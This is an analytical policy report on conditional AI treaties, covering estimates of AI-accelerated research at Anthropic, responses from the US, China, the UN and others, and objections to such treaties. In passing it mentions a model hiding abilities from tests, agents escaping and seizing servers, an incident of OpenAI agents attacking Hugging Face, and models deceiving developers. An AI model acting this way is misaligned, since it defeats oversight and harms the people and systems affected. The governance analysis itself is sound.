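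| Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| Google DeepMind's October report on its own progress | No significant speed-up |
| Epoch AI's independent tests, up to August | No recent speed-up |

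METR offers two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

A trigger that required AI alone to double the pace would probably not have been met, though the evidence doesn't rule it out. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. At a pace of 1.9, which is 0.9 above normal, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so on a simple reading AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. At the top of the interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives 2.4.

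A trigger based on researchers' productivity would have fired much sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. Overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Suppose that progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers' labor and on compute for experiments:

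rate of progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, labor must rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times requires about four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten because new improvements become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, though METR's criticism of the earlier survey is a reason to treat such reports with caution. By the same rule, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast. A treaty trigger set at that doubling could have been met while the overall pace of progress had hardly changed.

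The answer also differs between companies. Google DeepMind said in October that its internal capability index had risen steadily, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. If a treaty had paused only companies over the threshold, it might have stopped Anthropic and let Google continue. Pausing every company would have meant relying on one company's private data.

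Even a confirmed doubling would not show that AI progress had become a runaway process. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the findings as strong evidence that full automation is closer, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress.

### Observed or expected acceleration

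Anthropic's statements changed several times in three months, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describe:

- **August:** The public risk report said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version added that it was plausible the company did exceed that factor.
- **26 October:** A securities filing warned that Anthropic might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
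- **2 November:** An amended filing admitted that this had already occurred in the past, and said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November:** The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the company did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- **10 November:** A second amendment said that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

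The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. A treaty would have to specify which of the two counts.

Anthropic's statement of 10 November would have triggered a treaty that counted expected acceleration. Under a treaty that counted only observed acceleration, the parties could still have been arguing over whether the threshold had been crossed. Cotra had concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

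A trigger based on observations takes effect late because benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. If the rate of progress doubles and the parties need six months to confirm it, the company will by then have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. A trigger based on expectations can impose a duty sooner, but it relies on forecasts, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Zinner points out that the filing does not name the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration the company expects from them.

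Access to unreleased models also changes estimates of past progress. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, without a lasting change in its rate. Data from internal models make that argument untenable, and the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Inspectors who saw only released products might therefore have reported that nothing unusual was happening.

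Anthropic's policy is voluntary and requires no pause at this threshold, so the company could announce that it had met the threshold with fairly minor consequences for itself. A company or government that expected such an announcement to lead to a pause would have a strong reason to forecast slower progress.

### Which proposals would already bind

Miotti and Wasil's compute cap and MIRI's draft, if adopted as written, would each have prohibited new frontier training runs by autumn 2026. Miotti and Wasil's cap would also have made it illegal to possess gpt-oss-120B. Finke's imagined cap, set at about one data center's share of a frontier run, would have stopped the largest runs too. A Narrow Path's ban on AI improving AI would have outlawed much of the work behind Anthropic's code and research figures.

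The first stage of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would probably have applied too, because the estimate for Mythos is above every starting threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found in earlier treaty proposals. Amodei's speed limit would have triggered a wait whenever a company finished a much better model. A broad red line against self-replication would already cover some models, though a narrower one might not.

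Plan A would not bind anyone, because the United States and China have not made the agreement that starts it. A trigger that required AI to replace all of a company's researchers would not have fired either, since the Mythos 5.2 system card says that model does not seem close to doing so. The same goes for recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense, which requires full autonomy.

More data about AI would not show whether several other proposals have been triggered, because nobody has set their thresholds. These include the Conditional AI Safety Treaty's pause, IFP's if-then pacing, coordinated pausing and OpenAI's limits. Similarly, the Statement on Superintelligence doesn't specify whether today's research counts as developing superintelligence.

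A treaty that used Anthropic's threshold and counted only observed acceleration would have a defined trigger, but other governments couldn't tell whether it had been met because they can't see the evidence. Inspectors with METR's level of access could provide some of that evidence if the treaty let them share their findings with the other parties. But METR's investigation took eleven weeks, and in that time a company progressing at twice its old rate would make as much progress as it used to make in about five months.

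## How governments and the United Nations have responded

Only governments could write that kind of sharing into a treaty, and none has adopted any of the treaty proposals. Most have not replied to them. Governments have instead created hotlines, panels and voluntary accords that resemble parts of the proposals, usually for their own reasons.

The few direct replies have come mainly from individual legislators, who can press a government to negotiate but can't sign a treaty for it. Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* petition, more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union took up the Global Call for AI Red Lines at an event.

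President Trump gave the firmest refusal in his September 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly. He rejected the general idea of international control, so his refusal applies to every proposal that needs American membership.

### Washington's voluntary approach

Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements with AI companies to binding rules. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on advanced models because he disliked the text. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wouldn't do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony.

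The order encourages companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, explain that officials first use a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". That decision works a little like a trigger, since a consequence follows from an official finding. But the consequence is only a request, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Because the process is classified, a foreign government couldn't tell which models had met the criteria.

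The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of the early-access program. The standards institute that houses CAISI has only a consultative role. CAISI has separate testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new access would feed into them. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would rely on CAISI to judge American models, even though CAISI does not lead the early-access program.

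Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It calls for an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company could therefore lose government business for enforcing its own limits on military use.

Pax Silica, an American initiative, could unintentionally help a future treaty. The State Department launched it in December 2025 as a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. At its second summit, in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries issued a statement in favor of AI growth. The Netherlands, home of the chipmaking equipment company ASML, joined the partnership, and Taiwan endorsed its principles separately.

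The State Department is also offering money for a system that would record where chips and other goods come from and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. MIRI's chip registers and Plan A's tracing of sales would need similar records from many of the same places. But countries joined Pax Silica to trade more easily, and some might object if the United States later used the records to enforce a limit on AI.

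### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories:

- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia

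The accord covers advanced AI in general, although its title suggests an agreement about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also note in *AISN #83* that the accord uses the term to mean AI broadly.

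The new vocabulary could make a treaty ambiguous. If American officials use "super intelligence" for all AI, they might read a ban on superintelligence as covering even spam filters, while other governments would read it as a ban on something that doesn't exist yet. Negotiators would have to write out a definition, as Scher and colleagues did.

The text itself is a single page, followed by a page of signatures. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

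1. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that the model doesn't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

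If the auditor discovers that a half-trained model can hide its abilities from the company's tests, the auditor reports this to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes the problem. None of the four layers requires the company to stop training in the meantime, or sets a threshold at which a problem is too serious for training to continue. The company's board makes the final decision, whereas a conditional treaty would give that decision to someone outside the company.

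The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These meetings could eventually produce the kind of shared threshold that Alaga and Schuett's scheme would need, although the accord doesn't call for one.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legal requirement. Its text says it may eventually make sense to codify the measures in laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to do so. But the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

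Signatories and officials already disagree about what the accord achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. If the White House shares that view, the accord may make binding rules less likely, because officials can cite it as evidence that companies govern themselves.

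### The hotline with China

The accord involved only American companies. The main step towards cooperation with China came with Xi Jinping's state visit in September, when the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation.

A hotline can be useful even without limits on AI. If AI agents from an American company escaped during a test and took over servers in Shanghai, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident and how to recognize the agents, which could reduce the risk of retaliation. The company could keep training the model.

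The hotline resembles the secure channels in MIRI's path to a halt, but MIRI would add warnings before major training runs. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, while most of the treaty proposals are meant to work before then.

To turn the hotline into a conditional obligation, the two governments would have to define an incident and promise to report every one. They would also need a way to learn promptly about incidents at their own companies. Attaching a consequence, such as pausing similar models until both sides understood the cause, would be harder.

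Trump doesn't seem to want to go that far. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal on 2 October, soon after the progress at the summit. In November he spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi. Chinese negotiators would struggle to tell which statement was American policy, and a treaty that depended on the president's personal view could lose its main supporter within a week.

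### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have gone further than the White House, but none of their proposals was law as of early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major plans for regulating frontier AI. Senator Sanders's bill adds an outright ban to these options.

| Proposal | Stage reached | When its main power applies | What the government could do |
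|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's superintelligence bill | Unveiled 23 September | As soon as it is law | Enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July, later revised | When a model is dangerous | Block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff | Before the release of an advanced model | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Mostly 18 months after it becomes law | Place evaluators in companies, limit how fast capabilities grow |

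Sanders's bill is closest to the proposals for a prohibition. Only its temporary pause on other advanced AI is conditional. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which describes a national framework based on risk. The July version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, the sort of power a government would need to carry out a pause under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

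Much of the argument over the bill has been about whether it should override American state laws. An earlier draft, the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act, was heavily criticized because it would have done so. Policy Gradients explains that the July bill would still have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. By December, none of the three major plans would override stronger state laws, but the revised FRONTIER Act set no binding federal safety standards.

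The SAFE AI Act relates most clearly to pacing because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This power is stronger than IFP's incentives and broader than Amodei's waiting period. The act would also place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

Its 18-month delay is a serious weakness, because most of the progress it is meant to slow could happen before the limit takes effect. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, and models that now handle 27-hour tasks would handle tasks of about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work.

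All four are domestic plans, and none would bind China. They still matter for a treaty, because a president who promised another country to stop a dangerous training run would need the legal power to do so. Passing a plan that lets the government block a model would make that promise more believable.

### China's plan for a new organization

China has said more than the United States about international governance of AI, but little about limits on frontier models. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published in October 2023, calls for continued human control of AI, risk-based testing and a larger voice for developing countries. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. It sets no capability or compute threshold and doesn't mention a pause.

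China's initiative opposes exclusive groups, and Chinese officials could object to several treaty proposals on those grounds. MIRI's proposed coalition would deny chips to countries that stayed out, and Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first while keeping export controls. Plan A is less open to this objection because it would offer China a place near the frontier of AI development.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, whose main session the United States skipped. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the organization, according to Tanner and colleagues. It will probably be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation.

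At the conference, China's planning agency also released an action plan for AI cooperation. It covers eight areas, including security governance, computing and open ecosystems. Safety is therefore one part of a program that is mostly about spreading AI, whereas MIRI or ControlAI would use an international body mainly to restrict it.

A treaty that began with the United States and China would have to recruit other members, and the new organization could still help with this because China will be able to reach at least 29 governments through it. But if the United States sees the organization as a rival to its own partnerships, each country may bring its partners into a separate system with different rules.

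Chinese experts are also working on tests. In July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology started an international initiative to pool methods and resources for evaluating AI models. China isn't a member of the network of AI safety institutes, so a treaty triggered by a test result might first require Chinese experts and the network to agree on methods. They could begin this fairly modest project without either government accepting any limit.

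### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The General Assembly has created two bodies for AI, one for assessing evidence and one for discussion. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and Maria Ressa, who announced the call.

The panel described a dilemma that applies to any trigger. Good rules for AI depend on evidence, but governments that wait for conclusive proof of a danger may miss their chance to prevent it. The choice between observed and expected acceleration poses the same problem. The co-chairs didn't recommend a solution because they declined to make any policy recommendations, which they thought would politicize the panel's work.

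That restraint probably helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree with its co-chairs. But a finding that stopped an industry would be political no matter how carefully the experts reached it, so a treaty would have to give the panel a new task or create another body.

The panel also reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A compute limit agreed between those two countries would therefore directly cover about 90% of that computing power. Some other countries, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, have more influence than their share suggests because of their role in the chip supply chain.

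The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first international forum on AI to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

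More than 1,500 written submissions arrived before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank *capacity-building* (help with skills, institutions and infrastructure) first. Most other groups prioritized safety. This suggests that a treaty would attract more members by offering access to chips and models, as Plan A does, than by relying only on fear of superintelligence.

The Dialogue moves slowly compared with AI. The panel estimated that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be 2.7 to 5.7 times as long by the next session, in New York in May 2027, as they were at the first session ten months earlier. The General Assembly has authorized no sessions after that one, while the panel's mandate lasts three years.

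Experts and officials who discussed the Geneva meeting at a Brookings forum were cautiously positive. Several thought it had moved the UN's focus beyond capacity-building to safety and security, and some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear.

### What leaders said at the General Assembly

By September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, some leaders were speaking more urgently. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) gives the Future of Life Institute's account of the General Assembly's opening days.

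On 21 September, the scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The declaration resembles the Global Call's red line on systems that people can't shut down. However, a treaty would need both a principle and a test for it, and a government can agree with the principle without accepting a test.

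Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI the next day. Company employees had also used the word "pacing" in July, but Guterres did not propose a threshold or a speed limit. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland asked for stronger controls. Trump rejected international governance of AI the same day.

On 23 September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. It was unusual for executives to ask governments for more coordination than the most powerful government wanted. But they did not ask for a treaty, and a government could meet all their requests without companies slowing down.

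Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted governments to do much more. He asked every country to require licenses for both developing and releasing AI systems, make companies and sometimes their executives liable for serious harm, exclude unsafe companies from its market, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. Countries could do most of this without waiting for a treaty. A small country that excluded a company would lose access to the company's models without slowing its work much, but the EU's market is large enough that companies might change their practices to stay in it.

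Diplomats are closer to negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. In late September, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum asked states to begin talks in November on a legally binding instrument. Such a treaty would set a red line on a use of AI, so it would not need a capability trigger.

On 23 November, Guterres called for a global framework within a year. According to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), he wanted independent oversight to support it. His deadline is almost a year later than that of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A framework would be less demanding than the red lines, and might resemble the broad framework convention that Villalobos and Maas prefer.

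Guterres gave his farewell address in September and will leave office before the idea can be carried out, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it. If states wait until the Global Dialogue in May to start, they will have about six months left.

### The EU, Britain, Canada and the G7

The EU remains the only one of these governments with a binding rule based on training compute, the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it finalized the Digital Omnibus, a package that postponed the Act's obligations for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, by 16 months. Those obligations are separate from the duties on developers of the largest models. The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August.

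The EU had already passed the law when it postponed some of the main duties. If companies can persuade a legislature to postpone a duty with a fixed date, they will probably try even harder to delay a treaty duty whose start depends on a disputed test.

Britain has done more to test AI than to limit it. It hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration about AI's risks, and its AI Security Institute coordinates the international network of such institutes. But the government has not adopted ControlAI's bill, and in February 2025 it, like the United States, declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Canada has taken part in the same network. Some lawmakers in both countries support a ban on superintelligence, but neither government has promised one.

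The G7 countries met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. France invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, to a working lunch. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations. One covered children's safety online and included commitments on AI-generated abuse material and on how chatbots talk to children. The leaders also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

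The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's reporting framework for advanced AI, although ministers had updated it a month earlier. The omission doesn't prove that the leaders had lost interest, but they passed up a chance to promote the framework's voluntary reports, where a shared capability threshold would be easy to add.

The G7 made more detailed commitments on children's safety than on loss of control, probably because the harm to children is already visible and voters understand it. This fits Scholefield and colleagues' worry that people may respond only to concrete harm.

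### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, which Macron promoted, was the most direct attempt to get governments and companies to sign the same text. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries signed, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

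The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. Each signatory can therefore decide that a test isn't needed, so the promise loses most of its value when a company would rather not be tested.

The incident alerts and the hotline between Washington and Beijing both tie a response to a condition. Incident reporting seems to be the point on which governments can most easily agree, because it requires little of them and they don't have to decide how dangerous AI is. Reports could also help a later treaty by showing how often models escape or deceive their developers. However, neither arrangement obliges anyone to stop building a more capable model after an alert.

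OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all signed the White House Accord in September, but of the four, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call. If the Call's signatories later agreed on a costly limit, they would be competing with Google, Meta and every Chinese developer, none of which would be bound by it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning its own promise to pause.

### Whether a milestone would bind any government

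The EU comes closest to a conditional AI treaty, because its 27 members have accepted a law with a compute threshold. But the duties that apply above the threshold fall mainly on companies and don't require a pause, and the EU has no obligation to non-member countries to impose them.

Other governments have accepted less. Ministers meeting in Seoul in 2024 agreed to look for shared risk thresholds but have not announced any. The American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons contains no commitment that an advance in AI would trigger.

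As of early December 2026, no government has accepted an international obligation to pause or limit AI development, or to admit inspectors, once AI reaches a stated milestone.

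## Objections that such treaties are premature or harmful

Some critics object to AI treaties in general, whatever the trigger, and think governments are right to refuse them. Their objections reached a wider audience in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether to slow AI development.

### From the danger to a treaty

Someone can believe that superintelligence would be catastrophic and still doubt that a treaty is the answer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, separate the two questions. They were testing a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety argument, and for one trial they chose the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that has a draft treaty to go with it.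 On their simplified reading, the book needs four claims to be true together:

1. Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
2. Its goals would not be compatible with human survival.
3. It could overpower human oversight.
4. The first lethal failure would be final.

The case for signing the treaty also depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues for these two claims "far less fully".

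Suppose a minister gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The first four then have a 41% chance of all being true, and all six have a 26% chance. The minister could share most of these fears and still think the treaty probably wasn't the right response. But a 41% chance of catastrophe would call for drastic action of some kind, and a second-best remedy may be worth adopting if the best one is unavailable. The treaty's supporters should compare it with the alternatives, such as strict licensing by each country.

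The first four claims are uncertain too. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so much of the evidence consists of theories and analogies. In some experiments, for example, narrow AI agents pursued the wrong goal in unfamiliar surroundings, but researchers dispute how much the results apply to language models. Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could completely dismiss every serious doubt about the argument. They also note that heads of government have weaker grounds than usual for deferring to experts, because no one has experience with superintelligence.

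In principle, a country could join the treaty and leave later, or stay out and join later. But if the fourth claim is true, a country that stays out can reverse its choice only until the first lethal failure, which is a good reason not to demand certainty before acting.

An article on the legal site Just Security points out that most international rules are general enough to cover new inventions, and that the International Court of Justice has applied the ban on the use of force to all weapons, whatever their technology. General wording would spare negotiators from forecasting AI's development, but it would leave governments arguing about whether a particular training run broke the rule, which a trigger is meant to settle beforehand. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a stronger objection to a permanent numerical limit than to a treaty that its members can revise.

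### Whether companies can slow themselves down

AI companies might also be able to handle the problem without governments. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI threatens humanity. Days later, Amodei published his plan for pacing, and other executives took sides. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes their positions.

| Executive | Position in September 2026 |
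|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies and countries should coordinate a slowdown |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Supports pacing, which he says doesn't mean stopping |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agrees with the direction; wants an industry standards body |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Agrees with Amodei; wants competitors to test one another's models |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes deliberate pacing, but not under the control of a few companies |
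| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should slow itself when it needs to |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Market forces are enough; no new laws |

Zuckerberg argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful, including "significant liability" for harm. He gave the example of Meta, which had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he said, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

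Critics also ask why the companies that want coordination don't simply stop. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that they could in theory slow down at any time, but lists competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says he is "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

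Zuckerberg is right that a company doesn't need a treaty to take extra time over a product. But a product delay costs much less than a pause in research, and a company that paused its research alone would let its rivals get ahead. Liability is also a limited incentive. According to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), Meta agreed in August to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children. The settlement is large, but it came after the alleged harm. Nobody could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone, and a company can't pay damages many times greater than its own value.

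### If the other side cheats

A government that trusted a treaty might slow its own companies while a rival kept developing AI in secret. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that monitoring could be a serious obstacle even if states negotiated in good faith, because it would intrude on their activities. States might also promise to share AI's benefits and later stop. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

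Martin and Kelly (2026) reply in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. How well inspections would have to work depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats without getting caught gets *V*. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes racing and both get 1. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*V* + *p* on average, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above (*V* − 3)/(*V* − 1).

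| Value of cheating undetected | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 98% |

The values are invented, but they show why people who agree about inspection technology can disagree about the treaty. Fairly weak inspections are enough if advanced AI gives its owner a modest advantage, but they must be nearly perfect if a secret lead would let one country dominate the world. In the first row, a country gains so little from cheating that it prefers restraint anyway, perhaps because it fears losing control of its own superintelligence. A cautious government would want a wider margin than the table gives, since the formula leaves out the honest country's losses if inspectors miss a violation.

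Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That would follow if both governments saw the race as the first row describes it, or had inspections good enough for one of the other rows. Inspections of large data centers are much closer to that standard than inspections of research, so the objection still largely applies to treaties that restrict algorithms or the use of AI in research.

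### Losing ground to China

Even a well-inspected agreement might help China if the United States gave up a lead and got little in return. The White House doesn't want to lose that lead. Amodei shares the concern but argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" progress "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". Altman wrote that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness.

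Amodei's claim is a much stronger objection to a slowdown by one country than to a treaty between the United States and China. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. China will draw level in a year if the United States alone halves its speed, but the American lead in capability stays the same if both countries do. The claim also counts against Zuckerberg's preference for letting each company slow itself, since a cautious American company could lose its lead to a Chinese one.

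According to ABC News, Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Neither country would give up much of an advantage under this ban, so fear of China is a poor reason to refuse it. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still.

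Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with a deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because a small violation of an AI speed limit could give the violator a model that speeds up all its later work, whereas an extra missile didn't help anyone design a better one.

Other critics reject how Amodei describes the rivalry. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that he treats China as an existential threat instead of a country of people with the same basic fears, and that he doesn't mention the United Nations. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepts that AI needs governing but finds his essay least convincing on what kind of governance to choose. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that China was the first major power to formally propose a dedicated international AI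 institution. The proposal is some evidence that Beijing wants rules, but it doesn't show that China would accept a limit, because the proposed organization is mostly about spreading AI.

### The cost of going slower

According to Barrett and colleagues, the harms of halting frontier AI by mistake could include losing its economic, scientific, medical and military benefits and falling behind countries that didn't sign the treaty. Zuckerberg, who expects AI to bring "a very positive future for everyone", thinks developers should concentrate on making AI understand what users want and spend less time on catastrophic scenarios.

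Scher and colleagues answer that their agreement would preserve access to current, safe applications, but the objection mostly concerns the benefits of models that nobody has built yet.

A simple calculation shows how much the length of the delay matters. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, but building it without delay carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that prevents them all. Building it without delay would then yield, on average, 90 years' worth of benefits.

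- A delay of three months breaks even if it cuts the risk from 10% to about 9.8%.
- A five-year delay has to cut the risk to about 5%.
- A thirty-year halt leaves at most 70 years of benefits, so it loses even if it removes the risk completely.

This leaves out everything else the catastrophe would destroy, including the people alive at the time, and counting those losses would justify a much longer wait. It also leaves out people who would die during the delay from diseases that better AI might have cured. On almost any weighting of these losses, the benefits lost to delay are a serious argument against a halt lasting decades but a weak one against Amodei's speed limit.

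Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, questions whether speed is the right measure of success. He suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. Passengers accept safety checks because they can see what a crash does, but voters may be less patient with a rule that delays a cure to prevent something that has never happened.

### Who would gain power

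EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) discusses whether the companies' proposal is a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Karpf calls Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which Karpf thinks is winning the race. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals when they get in its way, and in February the company did drop its promise to pause.

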